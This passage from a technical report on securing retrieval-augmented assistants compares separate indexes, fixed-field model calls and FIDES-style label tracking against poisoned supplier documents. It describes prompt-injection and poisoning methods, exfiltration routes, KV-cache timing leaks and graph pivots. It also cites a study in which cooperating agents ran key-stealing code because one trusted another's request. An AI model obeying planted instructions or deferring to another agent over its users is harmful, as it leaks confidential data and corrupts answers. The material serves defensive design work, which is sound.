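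All three methods are designed for speed, and their indexes are not security boundaries. If VEDA put some of the merger plans in the same index as internal documents, an employee's search would cover both, and only the filter would keep the plans out of the answer. SIEVE's base index has the same weakness for every document in the collection.

A less obvious danger of copying is that it can put a supplier's text back in the same index as the firm's own documents. Han and colleagues call an index "pure" if the user may read everything in it. Copying keeps indexes pure, but purity doesn't depend on who can write to the documents. All of the manufacturer's staff may read Norvik's data sheet, while only purchasing staff may read the Norvik contract. Because purchasing staff search both, VEDA could copy the data sheet into the index that holds the contract. That index would be pure, but searches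 would again rank the supplier's text against the firm's own contract. After an attack, the firm would also have to find and delete every copy of the data sheet.

A company can still use these methods if it first divides its documents into separate indexes by sensitivity and write trust, then runs the optimiser inside each index. For example, the manufacturer could let HoneyBee split its 500,000 internal chunks by department, but should never let it partition all million chunks together. This approach would lose some of the speed gain because the optimiser could no longer group documents from different indexes.

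### Thousands of small indexes

Every index has a fixed overhead for its files, settings and logs. This overhead matters little with five indexes, but with thousands it can be larger than the data itself. Tian and colleagues measured it for RedNote, a social network that stores short notes about each of its 400 million users so that its language models can personalise their answers.

Most users have very few notes. When each user had a separate collection in Qdrant, the collections of users with ten notes or fewer took up 8,327 times as much disk space as the data in them. For users with more than 500 notes, the ratio was 12. One server could create only about 10,000 collections before it ran out of the handles that an operating system uses to keep files open.

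Putting all users in one collection removed most of that overhead but slowed the searches. As the collection grew from 400,000 to 400 million users, the database read 25 times as much data to answer the same queries about the same users. RedNote therefore built its own storage engine, which gives each user a private collection in software but stores all the collections in shared files. The engine cut the hardware cost by more than 90%. For security, this is closer to a partition than to a separate index, since all users' data goes through one engine.

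The manufacturer's smallest class has 10,000 chunks, so the fixed overhead should be small compared with its data. A consultancy that wanted a separate index for each of 20,000 clients would run into both of RedNote's problems and would do better with partitions.

### Answers that separation loses

An engineer who asks whether the tolerances in Norvik's latest data sheet still meet the contract needs text from two indexes. If the assistant searches only one, it might say that it can't find the other document, or it might guess.

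A company can estimate how often this will happen from its existing logs. In the earlier example, 40 of the month's prompts held both Norvik's data sheet and confidential or restricted text. Separation protects the answers to these prompts, but it could also make them worse by leaving out a document they need. Someone can read the 40 prompts and count how many needed both documents. If five did, the company can leave those questions to a person. If 35 did, it will need a safe way to combine the two sources, or staff will start pasting contracts into other tools.

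The system can also miss answers by searching the wrong indexes. Choosing indexes by the user's permissions is easy to automate. HoneyBee, for instance, prepares a table of the partitions for each combination of roles and looks up the user's entry when a question arrives. Choosing by the subject of the question is less reliable, because a question like "Can we get longer terms from Norvik?" could refer to the contract, the firm's general policy or an offer that Norvik emailed last week.

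If a router chose the right index for 95% of questions and the search then found the right document 80% of the time, the whole system would find it 76% of the time. These rates are illustrative, and a company would need to measure its own. Routing errors are hard to notice because the wrong index still returns its three best chunks, and the model may write a plausible answer from them. Where possible, the company should choose the index based on the user's task. For example, a question typed into the contract-management screen can always go to the contracts index, with no need to interpret the wording.

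Separation can also improve answers by removing articles that outrank the right one. For roughly 13% of the test questions in the Dell system, the right article ranked between fourth and tenth and never reached the model. If some of the higher-ranked articles had belonged to a class the question didn't need, a separate index would have moved the right article up, perhaps into the prompt. How many of the 13% would benefit depends on how often the higher-ranked articles come from another class, which Dell's figures don't measure.

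Separation could therefore improve or worsen answers overall. Zhong and colleagues and Han and colleagues measured speed, memory and recall. Recall is only a rough guide to answer quality, because missing a chunk does no harm if two others repeat the same policy, but makes a correct answer impossible if that chunk held the only clause on payment terms. The manufacturer would learn more by asking both systems a few hundred real questions and having staff who know the contracts grade the answers.

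### Keeping copies and indexes in step

Some documents seem to belong in two indexes. The manufacturer's purchasing policy is an internal document, but the contracts team wants it beside the contracts. If the firm stores a copy in each index and updates only one, two employees can get different answers to the same question, each citing a genuine source. Storing the policy once and searching both indexes is usually better. If the firm needs copies, it should load them from one master file and regularly compare their hashes with the master's.

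*Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) compares a system built from a vector database, a PostgreSQL database and a cache with one that keeps everything in PostgreSQL. The three-part system needed about 1,800 lines of code to keep its parts consistent, and the single database about 120. The comparison identified seven ways the three parts could become inconsistent and none for the single database, which saves a document and its embedding in one operation that succeeds or fails as a whole. These figures come from comparing different products, and five indexes with no shared documents would need much less synchronisation. But a firm that copies documents between indexes also has to handle the case where one update succeeds and the other fails.

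Replacing the embedding model is another recurring job, and it means rebuilding every index because embeddings from different models aren't comparable. *Succeeding at Scale* (2026) describes a search service in which every customer has a separate index, and calls retraining the document model and rebuilding all the indexes "an expensive and operationally heavy process". The service instead adjusts only the part of the model that embeds questions, so the stored embeddings stay valid.

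Switching to a new embedding model takes the manufacturer about as much computing with five indexes as with one, because there are still a million chunks to embed. But the manufacturer has to plan five rebuilds, each with its own credential and checks. Until the last rebuild finishes, the system has to embed each question with the old model for some indexes and the new model for others.

A busy team might save effort by loading new documents in large, infrequent batches. Das and colleagues measured how batch size affects recall by adding 60,000 vectors to an index of 100,000. The final recall for the top ten results was 99.44% with batches of 1,000 and 99.01% with batches of 20,000. Most companies can ignore a loss that small, but they may not be able to ignore the delay. If the firm updates its contracts index once a week, the assistant could quote Norvik's old payment terms for up to seven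 days after both sides sign new ones.

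## Answering from several indexes without mixing them again

The manufacturer's five locations keep Norvik's text away from the contracts only if the assistant doesn't mix their results again. Suppose the assistant searches every index the purchasing manager is allowed to read, merges the results by score and gives the model the top three chunks. Norvik's three planted paragraphs still outscore the contract clause and the purchasing policy, so they fill all three places, as they did in the mixed index.

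For any set of documents, merging the lists gives the same top k as a mixed index. A chunk in the mixed index's top k has fewer than k chunks ranked above it. Its own index contains only some of those chunks, so it is in the top k there too, and merging puts it back in the same place. This assumes exact search and the same scoring in every index. Approximate search may change a few results, but not in a way that protects anyone. For a user who is allowed to read everything, the firm's five indexes would therefore produce the same prompts as one mixed index. The firm would still have separate write credentials and quicker recovery, which don't depend on how the assistant answers.

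The system could instead take the best chunk from each of three indexes. The contract clause would always be included, so Norvik couldn't displace it. But every prompt would put outside text next to confidential text, which happened only 18% of the time when three chunks were drawn at random from the mixed index. This design could therefore create more exposure than not separating the indexes.

Tests of access control won't reveal the problem. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorted 118 papers on RAG defences by what each one measured, and put blocking unauthorised documents in a different family from resisting poisoned ones. A system can pass every access-control test and still mix Norvik's text with the contract, because the manager is authorised to read both. *Contextual Candour* (2026) makes the related point about disclosure that controls on retrieval can't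 govern what a model does with text once it is in the prompt.

The damage from a poisoned source therefore depends on which texts enter the same model call and what the output of that call can do. Four designs handle this differently, and one example helps compare them. An engineer who is allowed to read the Norvik contract asks whether the casting tolerance on Norvik's website still meets it. The contract allows a deviation of 0.3 mm and also states the price the firm pays. The website gives 0.5 mm, so the correct answer is no. Someone who controls the web page could change the figure to 0.2 mm, or hide an instruction in the page to send the contract price to an outside address.

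### One index for each request

Before it searches, the system picks one index based on the screen the person is using or on the question, and issues a credential for that index only. It then builds the prompt from that index's results and generates an answer.

The engineer has to query each index separately and compare the answers, 0.3 mm from the contracts index and 0.5 mm from the supplier index. Poisoned text on the web page can falsify the second answer, but it can't change the first or leak the price. This holds only if each request starts with an empty context. If the chat includes the first answer in the second prompt, the contract's terms and the web page are in the same context again.

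This design makes every comparison harder, along with any question where the right index is unclear. But routing doesn't always make answers worse. *RAGAL* (2026) describes a technical support assistant at a government agency that steers questions about procedures towards certain classes of document. This routing and a search that combines keywords and embeddings together raised the score on the agency's own test from 62% to 81%. The agency made both changes to improve quality, and the figures don't separate their effects.

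### A separate assistant for each class

Here each class has its own assistant, with its own index, chat history, cache and tools. The supplier assistant might be allowed to browse the web, while the contracts assistant cannot send anything outside the company, even by loading an image. The assistants don't share a conversation, so nobody has to remember to clear one.

The engineer now works in two windows. Typing "0.5 mm" into the contracts assistant transfers only that number, but pasting in the whole web page transfers everything on it, including any hidden instruction, and so removes the boundary between the two assistants. A developer would also remove that boundary by later letting the assistants send each other free text.

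Follow-up questions are affected most, because neither assistant has access to the other's latest answers. Staff also have to know which assistant to ask, and somebody has to maintain each one. The design suits a small class of data with few users, such as the manufacturer's merger plans and disciplinary files, better than everyday purchasing.

### Separate model calls that return fixed fields

A system can also read both sources itself, but in separate model calls that may return only values of a set kind:

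1. From the engineer's question alone, the system works out that it needs one tolerance, in millimetres, from each source.
2. One call reads the web page and returns a number between 0.0 and 9.9.
3. Another call reads the contract clause and returns a number in the same range.
4. Ordinary code compares the numbers and fills in a fixed sentence, which tells the engineer that the website gives 0.5 mm and the contract allows 0.3 mm.

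A planted instruction can make the call in step 2 return 0.2, and the engineer will then read that the castings comply. It can't change the contract's figure or access the price, because the contract was never in the same call. It also can't pass itself on to a later call, because the call's output is far too small to hold an instruction. A yes or no carries one bit, and a number with 100 possible values carries about 6.6 bits.

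A developer could undo much of this by giving the contract clause to the call that reads the web page and asking whether the page complies. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) models this kind of design and assumes that the attacker decides what the isolated model answers, and that the answer can depend on everything in the query, including secrets. Three answers with 100 possible values each are enough to encode a six-digit price, since 100³ is a million. The attacker would still need to see the answers, but it is simpler to keep the contract out of any call that reads outside text.

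*RobustRAG*, which Xu and colleagues class among the defences that act after retrieval, also processes passages before combining the results. Its guarantee holds only while the number of corrupted passages stays under a limit. The guarantee helps when ten pages cover the same fact, but it can't help the engineer, who needs to know what Norvik's website says and has only that website as a source.

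Open-ended questions such as "How does Norvik's new warranty compare with ours?" are the weak point, because a few numbers can't answer them. If the developer adds a free-text summary field, the summary can carry instructions from the web page into the next call. Filtering out copied phrases doesn't replace restricting the format. In an experiment that accompanies their survey, Liu and colleagues used a filter that cut the copying of 20-token passages to zero, but an attacker with three questions still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts.

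### One prompt with labels that follow the text

The remaining option is to put text from several indexes in the same prompt, track what has gone into it, and block risky actions afterwards. This is information-flow control, and the Bell-LaPadula and Biba rules are early examples.

The best-documented version for language models is Microsoft's FIDES. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a system for agents, which are assistants that can use tools such as email. A label in FIDES can record who may read a piece of data and whether it is trusted. When the system combines two texts, only people who may read both may read the result, and the result is untrusted if either text is. For example, if purchasing staff and engineers may read the contract and all staff may read the web page, only purchasing staff and engineers may read an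 answer based on both.

Two rules then decide what the agent may do:

- It may take a consequential action, such as making a payment, only if the decision and its details come from trusted text.
- It may send data out only if every recipient is allowed to read that data.

The second rule doesn't stop an attacker from hijacking the agent, but it limits what the attacker can gain. Costa and colleagues get the strongest protection by applying both rules.

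If every web page went straight into the prompt, the whole conversation would become untrusted at once and the agent could do very little. FIDES delays this:

1. When a tool returns something less trusted than the conversation so far, the system stores it in a variable. The planner, the model that decides what to do next, sees only the variable's name.
2. The planner can pass the variable to a tool without reading it.
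3. It can also ask an isolated model, which has no tools, a question about the contents. The answer goes into another variable, and the planner can limit it to yes or no or to a list of choices.
4. If that isn't enough, the planner can open the variable. The conversation then takes on the variable's label.
5. Before each tool call, ordinary code checks the labels against the rules.

For the engineer's question, the contract clause enters the conversation and the web page goes into a variable. If the isolated model returns just the tolerance, the protection is much the same as with fixed fields. If the planner opens the whole page, the page and the contract are in one prompt, and a hidden instruction can change anything in the answer, including what it says about the contract. The instruction still can't cause the price to be emailed to Norvik, because the untrusted page influenced the decision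 to send the email and Norvik isn't allowed to read the contract (or at least not the copy with the firm's notes).

By default, FIDES treats the reply to the user as harmless and doesn't check it. This matters for RAG because in EchoLeak, the secret leaked through an image in the reply. Costa and colleagues note that FIDES can check replies as well. A company whose assistant displays images or links would need to turn that on.

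### What FIDES stopped and what it cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attacks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. The planner ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The table shows how many attacks succeeded, and then the percentage of ordinary tasks completed without an attack.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
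|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, no checks | 21 | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES with checks | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Averaged over the four environments, the ordinary agent completed 84% of tasks and FIDES with checks completed 50%. The checks alone would have reduced the ordinary agent to 42%, so hiding text in variables recovered some of the loss. Many of the failures were intentional. For example, several banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and do what it says, which the rules forbid. Using a better model, OpenAI's o1, raised FIDES's completion rate on the travel tasks from 41% to 68%.

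The zero needs careful interpretation because the researchers labelled a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, which made the labels correct by construction. They also removed some attacks that the benchmark had counted as successful, including ones that only altered the text of an answer. That definition of failure is reasonable for an agent that moves money, but for an assistant that only answers questions, altered text is most of the harm that poison can do.

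FIDES also doesn't stop indirect leaks. Someone who can see which tools the agent uses, and in what order, may be able to infer something about the data behind its decisions.

An assistant that only answers questions rarely takes a consequential action, so the rules would seldom block it. It would probably lose much less than 34 percentage points of usefulness, but the protection it gained would also be smaller and mostly against leaks. The case for tracking labels gets stronger as the assistant becomes able to send messages, save data and make payments.

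### FIDES's successors in 2026

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (May 2026) announced that FIDES was available in the company's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Researchers have meanwhile tried to reduce the method's overhead and find out exactly what it guarantees.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) introduces Prudentia, an agent built on FIDES. Prudentia tells the planner the rules so that it can avoid breaking them. The researchers let a person approve any action the rules would block, then counted how often the agent had to ask. With OpenAI's o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of the AgentDojo tasks without asking anyone, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an ordinary agent that asked before every consequential action. With o4-mini, Prudentia asked about half as often as FIDES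 (19.2 times against 36.8 over the whole benchmark) but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%).

Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a text instead of asking them to approve each action based on it. An email with ten tasks then requires one question instead of ten. This looks risky in retrieval, because a person who vouches for a web page may miss instructions hidden in it. The experiments assumed that people always spot and reject an attack.

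On WASP, a benchmark in which agents use copies of GitLab and Reddit, Prudentia blocked every attack and never had to ask for approval. Attackers diverted the ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and the site. But the WASP tasks were to upvote a post or comment on it, which the agent could do without reading what strangers had written. An agent can't answer the engineer's question that way, because the answer is on the web page.

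Dongol used computer-checked proofs to study when an agent should lose access to its tools. An agent passes the test if an attacker can learn nothing from it that they couldn't also learn from an identical agent whose model never obeys outside text. The proofs show that an agent passes if, by the time it first reads outside text, it has permanently lost every tool an instruction could misuse. Suppose the assistant can send email and reads Norvik's web page, then the contract, and only then loses access to email. A planted instruction can make it email the price before it loses access. Removing email between the two documents still leaves anything from earlier in the session at risk.

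Similarly, if the engineer approves the use of email in general, a planted instruction can make the agent send something else under that approval. Approving the exact message prevents this, although an attacker who can time the messages may still learn whether a secret matches the approved text. Dongol's main theorem covers only injections that trigger a single tool call, and only agents that fix their plan before reading anything untrusted, not those that choose each step as they go. Because the theorem concerns only leaks, an agent can satisfy it and still give a false answer.

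Where the check runs also matters. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, studied people who trick an assistant into revealing private information, for example by inviting it to fill in its part of a shared page. Instructions to protect privacy often failed because the model had to recognise the trick first. The researchers' system, FlowSeal, runs a check outside the conversation whenever the assistant writes or shares anything. It cut leaks in the shared-page attack from 52.2% to 0.5% and completed 72.4% of legitimate tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best alternative. The tests support putting the check outside the prompt, but they left out prompt injection, so they don't show how FlowSeal would handle a poisoned document.

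All these systems share a weakness that *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls label explosion. After enough steps, everything carries every label, so the labels no longer distinguish anything. Some newer methods try to track influence more finely. Agent-Sentry, for example, checks whether untrusted sources influenced the sensitive details of a tool call, according to *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026). Finer tracking lets a system do more work, but it relies on estimating what influenced a model's output, and a wrong estimate can remove a label that should have stayed.

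### Choosing between the four designs

The table shows what someone who controls Norvik's web page could do to the engineer's question under each design.

| Design | Effect of a false tolerance | Effect of a planted instruction | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One index per request | The engineer compares the contract with a false figure | Can change only the answer about the website | Comparisons, and questions that don't point to one index |
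| Separate assistants | The same | The same, unless someone pastes the page into the contracts assistant | Comparisons and follow-ups |
| Fixed fields | The code wrongly reports that the castings comply | Can change only the website's figure | Anything open-ended |
| Labels in one prompt | The model may wrongly report that the castings comply | Can change the whole answer, but can't send the price out if the checks cover every route | Tasks where outside text has to trigger an action |

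None of the designs detects the false tolerance, but only the shared prompt allows the poison to reach the contract as well.

The manufacturer could use one index per request by default and build fixed fields for comparisons that staff make often, such as tolerances, prices and delivery dates. It could choose which fields to build first by looking at the 40 prompts a month that held both Norvik's data sheet and sensitive text. Labels in a shared prompt are worth the effort for open-ended comparisons, provided the assistant can't send anything out while it has both texts. If the manufacturer can't prevent that, a person should read the two documents instead.

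### Other places where separated text meets

Even when the final prompt is clean, other parts of the system may handle text from several indexes at once:

- **Routers and query rewriters.** A router that reads the whole conversation can pick up a planted instruction from an earlier result and search the contracts index. It should see only the user's question and identity. A rewriter has the opposite problem, because it may add the contract's tolerance to a question that then goes to an outside search engine.
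- **Rerankers and summarisers.** Some rerankers score one chunk at a time, so Norvik's text can only compete for a place. Others give a language model the whole list, and a planted sentence can then influence how it ranks the contract. *LeakDojo* (2026) studies rerankers, rewriters and summarisers for their effect on leaks, which is a good reason to include them in any security test.
- **Answer caches.** A cache has to keep answers apart by write trust as well as by sensitivity. Otherwise it can give an answer based on Norvik's page to someone who asked for reviewed sources only.
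- **Conversation memory.** *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a running risk score for each session, with retrieval limited to less sensitive documents as the score rises. For poisoning, a fixed rule is easier to check: once outside text has entered a conversation, that conversation can't search confidential indexes. Memory that lasts between sessions needs labels too, since Xu and colleagues list several attacks that plant records in an agent's memory to affect later decisions.
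- **Logs.** A full log holds the question, the chunks and the answer together. If the firm indexes its logs so that support staff can search them, it has built a new mixed index.
- **Generated documents.** The labelling rule for derived text applies to saved answers too, even if an engineer files one under their own name.

### Saved model state

Text from different indexes can meet in the model servers' cache, which the people who design the indexes never see. When a model reads a prompt, it calculates a set of numbers for each token, known as the KV state. Servers save this state and reuse it when another prompt begins with the same text. Large installations also keep saved states in a store that many servers share.

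Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving*, found that the shared store can fail to separate entries that each server separates correctly. A server can keep customers' entries apart by adding a secret value, called a salt, to each customer's entries. The three connectors they examined for vLLM, a popular program for running models, looked up entries in the shared store by the text and some basic facts about the model, without the salt.

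An attacker could then guess a prompt, send it and time the response. A fast response suggested that someone else had already sent the same text. In the tests, this identified the victim's prompt with 93% accuracy. The attacker needs a list of candidate prompts, but that list may be easy to write when the only unknown is a price in a standard clause. The guess also has to match from the start of the prompt, so a prompt that opens with varied text is harder to test.

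The shared store caused errors even without an attacker. Companies often adapt one model to different tasks by adding small sets of extra weights called adapters. When a server reused state that a different adapter had produced, accuracy fell from 0.94 to 0.64.

The researchers fixed both problems by including the salt, the adapter and other settings in the lookup. Response times changed by no more than 0.34 milliseconds, though the store grew because fewer requests could share entries. A company that runs its own models can give each class of documents its own salt and check that the shared store uses it in lookups, but a company that rents a model has to ask the provider whether its store does this.

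### Following links out of a search

Some RAG systems add a knowledge graph, a network that links documents to the people, firms and products they mention. The system retrieves a few chunks, picks out the names in them, and uses the graph to find other documents with the same names. This helps with questions that need several documents, but it can also retrieve documents from outside the index that the user was allowed to search.

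Thornton (2026), in *Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG*, describes an engineer who asks what a login service depends on. The search returns only documents the engineer may read. One of them mentions the service, the graph links the service to a supplier called CloudCorp, and CloudCorp leads to another company's confidential incident reports. The system checks the engineer's permissions during the search but not when it follows the links.

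Thornton measured how often a prompt contained at least one document that the user wasn't allowed to read. The questions were ordinary, with no planted text.

| Collection | Search only | Search plus graph | Graph with permissions checked again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 invented company documents | 0% | 95% | 0% |
| 50,000 emails from Enron | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| 887 sections of US company filings | 0% | 9% | 0% |

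In the invented collection, an average of 16 of the 110 items in each prompt were forbidden. Planting documents made every test question leak, but leaks were already common without them. Removing all the deliberately shared names made little difference, because the software also linked documents through dates and sums of money.

Every leak followed exactly two links, from a permitted chunk to a name and from the name to a forbidden chunk. Checking permissions again after following the links stopped all of them and added almost no delay. But the check also removed some useful material. It excluded names because they belonged to no particular department or company, and the number of permitted items fell from 94 to 56. Thornton concedes that this amounts to switching off links through names, and suggests labelling each name with the groups whose documents mention it.

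The check still worked when Thornton randomly changed up to 5% of the sensitivity labels, mainly because it also compared which department or company owned each document. A firm that divides its documents only by sensitivity would have no second label to compare.

Permission checks alone also don't keep out poisoned text. The engineer is allowed to read both the Norvik contract and Norvik's website. Both mention Norvik, so the graph connects them in two links, and a search of the contracts index alone could bring the web page into the prompt without violating any permission. To prevent this, the firm has to check write trust as well as permissions after each link, or build a separate graph for each index.

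## Poisoning that separation does not contain

Even if separation keeps Norvik's text out of every prompt that holds the contract, the false statement about seven-day payment is still in the supplier index, where anyone who searches can retrieve it. In the earlier example, separation protects the 40 answers a month whose prompts also held sensitive text, but not the other 110.

Some of the 110 may matter a great deal. A supplier's web page listing the safe working load of a lifting hook is public, but if someone changes the figure, an engineer who trusts the system's answer could overload the hook.

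Separation also can't stop poisoning by people who already have write access to trusted sources. A buyer with permission to edit the contracts folder can plant a false clause there, and so can anyone who steals the buyer's password. Separate credentials limit both to the indexes that the buyer's account can write to, which helps little if the account can write to most of them.

Poisoned content can also pass review. The owner of a price list will probably notice an absurd price but may well miss one that is 4% too high. If the owner approves it, separation then helps the attacker, because the assistant treats the price as reviewed and no longer retrieves the supplier's invoice that would have contradicted it.

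The damage depends on how easily a planted text gets from its index into a prompt and how often the model then treats it as true.

### How few documents it takes

Many later studies compare their attacks with an early one called PoisonedRAG. *I can make your LLM believe what I want* reports that 97% of PoisonedRAG attacks succeeded with five planted texts among 2,681,468 genuine ones, even when the attacker couldn't see inside the system.

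Research on planted instructions has often skipped the retrieval step, either by putting the malicious text straight into the prompt or by having the user ask for "the latest email" when the attacker had sent it. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao et al., USENIX Security 2026) tested whether ordinary questions would retrieve such text. It used 100 questions for each of 11 public collections and planted one text per question.

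A planted instruction alone never reached the top five results in any collection. Adding a few words chosen to make it rank highly put it in the top five nearly every time in most collections and more than 80% of the time in the two hardest. On a collection of financial questions, the attack succeeded 90% to 100% of the time against each of eight embedding models. Preparing a text cost about $0.21 per question with a commercial model.

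The attacker needs to know or guess which embedding model the company uses. Text prepared for one model usually worked on others from the same family but often failed on unrelated ones. Keeping the model private therefore gives the company some protection, though an insider probably knows which one it uses.

Poisoned text that reaches the prompt must still change what the model does. Chang and colleagues planted an instruction to answer "yes" to everything, and it worked between 10% and 100% of the time, depending on the open model and the collection. They also tested email assistants built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. With a single assistant, an instruction to give a chosen answer worked at most 16% of the time, although the search almost always found the email. With several cooperating agents, an instruction to run code that stole login keys worked in up to 80% of trials. They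 suggest that the agent that ran the code trusted a request from another agent and never received the email behind it.

A planted false statement can affect an answer without the model following any instructions in the document. Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *Coverage Is Not Containment*, planted ten documents for each target question in a collection of 100,000. The ten documents took all ten places in the results, and a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, repeated the planted claim for 88% of the questions, compared with none when the documents were absent. The claim was a made-up code, and the planted documents had pushed all the genuine ones out of the prompt, so the model had nothing to check it against.

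*Document poisoning in RAG systems*, which Amine Raji posted as aminerj in March 2026, describes a much smaller test. The collection held five genuine documents, one of which gave a company's revenue as $24.7 million. Raji added three false documents, written as official corrections, that gave the figure as $8.3 million. The same Qwen model reported false figures 95% of the time, even though the document with the correct figure was also in the prompt.

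| Study | Genuine documents | Planted texts per question | Attacks that changed the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 2,681,468 | 5 | 97% |
| Chang and colleagues, open models | About 26,000 to 8.8 million | 1 | 10% to 100% |
| Pathak and Sharma | 100,000 | 10 | 88% |
| Raji | 5 | 3 | 95% |

The rates aren't directly comparable because the studies used different models and different definitions of success. But the number of planted texts stays between one and ten, while the collections range from five documents to millions.

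### Does a smaller index make poisoning easier?

Poisoning a mature collection does not seem to take proportionally more planted documents. Raji, who called the five-document collection the best case for an attacker, expected otherwise. At three planted documents for every five genuine ones, an attacker would need 600,000 false chunks to poison the manufacturer's million, but PoisonedRAG succeeded with five in a collection more than twice that size.

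Chang and colleagues found no link between the size of a collection and the success of their attack. Success depended on how well the genuine documents matched the question, which they measured by the score of the fifth-best genuine document. A planted text has to beat that score to enter the top five. In a medical collection where the score averaged about 0.64, every attack succeeded. In a large collection of web passages, it averaged 0.75 for questions where the attack worked and 0.82 for those where it failed.

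Pathak and Sharma explain that a collection's size alone doesn't matter, because a planted document competes only with documents close to the question. Adding a million pages about other subjects leaves that competition unchanged. *semantic-chameleon*, a software project for testing such attacks, reports results that illustrate the same point. In a company's working collection of 156,777 documents, generic poison was never retrieved, while poison written to suit the collection was always retrieved in first place.

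Separation can still make matters worse by removing genuine documents that would outrank a planted text. Taking chunks out of an index can lower the score that a planted text has to beat, or leave it unchanged, but can never raise it. For the manager's question about payment terms, the three best genuine chunks in the mixed index score 0.82, 0.79 and 0.74, so a planted paragraph that scores 0.70 stays out of the prompt. The top two are the contract clause and the purchasing policy. If they are moved to other indexes, the best genuine chunks in the supplier index might score 0.74, 0.68 and 0.65, and the planted paragraph would then enter the prompt.

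A paragraph that scores 0.86 would have been retrieved either way, so the drawback applies mostly to text that nobody optimised, such as a clumsy attack, an outdated brochure or a supplier's honest mistake. The drawback still matters because these are probably more common than skilled attacks, but it affects questions that the firm has already decided to answer from untrusted sources.

Losing contrary evidence may be the more serious effect. *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (Pereira, Maia and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring it. The study tested all 432 combinations of two question sets, three search methods, three numbers of retrieved passages, three arrangements of databases, two chunk sizes, two chunk overlaps and two language models, then used regression to estimate the average effect of each choice.

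The database arrangements were one poisoned database, two databases with poison in one, and two with poison in both. Adding up the regression estimates gives these differences from the single poisoned database:

| Arrangement | Position of the poison in the results | Successful attacks | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two databases, one poisoned | 1.7 places lower | 4.4 points fewer | 6.0 points more |
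| Two databases, both poisoned | 0.1 places lower | 1.8 points more | 0.6 points fewer |

Adding a clean second database helped, but poisoning it as well cancelled the benefit. The second database was a copy of the first, and the system drew on both for its answers, so the experiment tested giving the model additional sound evidence. The setup with the clean copy resembles merging indexes more than separating them. None of these studies ran the same poison against a mixed index and then against its separated parts, the comparison a designer would find most useful.

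The effects are also modest. Changing the language model from Llama 4 Scout to OpenAI's larger gpt-oss-120b raised the attack success rate by 16.9 points, almost four times as much as the clean database lowered it. The larger model declined to answer less often and relied on poisoned text more often.

On present evidence, competition from sound documents is a weak reason to keep a mixed index, particularly for contracts and merger plans, but a good reason not to divide documents more finely than trust and sensitivity require. The manufacturer could also put two independent sources for the same facts in the supplier index, such as Norvik's data sheet and a distributor's catalogue. An attacker would then have to displace the second source or poison it too.

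### How many passages to retrieve

Pereira and colleagues found that, compared with retrieving two passages, retrieving three raised the chance of including a poisoned one by 4.2 percentage points, and retrieving five raised it by 9.2.

The number of passages in the prompt wasn't among the five strongest influences on whether an attack succeeded, so its average effect was below 4.4 points. The regression therefore doesn't show that the shortest prompt is the safest. More passages bring in more poison, but also more evidence against it. Which effect was larger depended on the search method, and longer lists often helped the attacker when the search was poor at ranking sound documents first.

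The number of places in the prompt matters more when one attacker can fill them all. A limit on chunks from the same author would have kept Raji's three documents from entering the prompt together, if they came from one account. Outsiders can publish under several names, so the limit is most useful in the internal and reviewed indexes, where each account belongs to a known employee. None of these studies includes a test of such a limit.

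### Detecting poison as it arrives

Raji tried five defences. The most effective on its own was checking the embeddings of new documents for anomalies, such as several very similar documents arriving together. This cut the attack's success rate from 95% to 20%, and it needs no extra model because the system already produces the embeddings. Stronger instructions to the language model reduced the rate only to 85%. All five defences together reduced it to 10%, half the rate with anomaly detection alone.

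daily.dev's *Document poisoning in RAG systems*, a summary of Raji's article, places access control far behind anomaly detection and reports that cleaning the text on arrival had no effect. This ranking shouldn't count against separate indexes. Raji's planted documents were already in the collection that answered the question, so the attacker had passed any boundary before the test began.

Readers of Raji's article raised several objections. One argued that a library of five documents with three added to it was working as intended. Another pointed out that a person who read the same eight documents without knowing where they came from could make the same mistake. A third thought the anomaly check was impractical because it compares each new chunk with everything already stored, and genuine documents often overlap.

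Speed is the weaker part of that third objection. Pathak and Sharma compared new documents with a fixed set of sample questions and with other documents arriving at the same time. Their checks took 0.29 milliseconds per document, about a tenth of the time needed to index it, and didn't slow down as the collection grew. Overlap is the harder problem because legitimate documents also resemble one another. A revised price list looks like the old one, and a supplier launching a product may upload a dozen similar pages in one afternoon.

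How far can a better detector go? Pathak and Sharma proved a limit for any check that sees only the incoming documents and a set of sample questions:

share of attacks caught − share of genuine uploads flagged ≤ d

Here d is the total variation distance, which measures how much attacks and genuine uploads differ in the data available to the check. It is 0 if they are identical in that data and 1 if they never overlap. If d were 0.03, a check that flagged 1% of genuine uploads could catch at most 4% of attacks, regardless of its design.

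The inequality is a standard result, so the argument depends on whether d is close to zero. To estimate d, Pathak and Sharma trained a classifier on thousands of examples, using every measurement they could devise. When set to flag 1% of all genuine uploads, the classifier caught 4.2% of attacks and flagged 3.8% of the genuine uploads most like them, so it could hardly tell the two apart.

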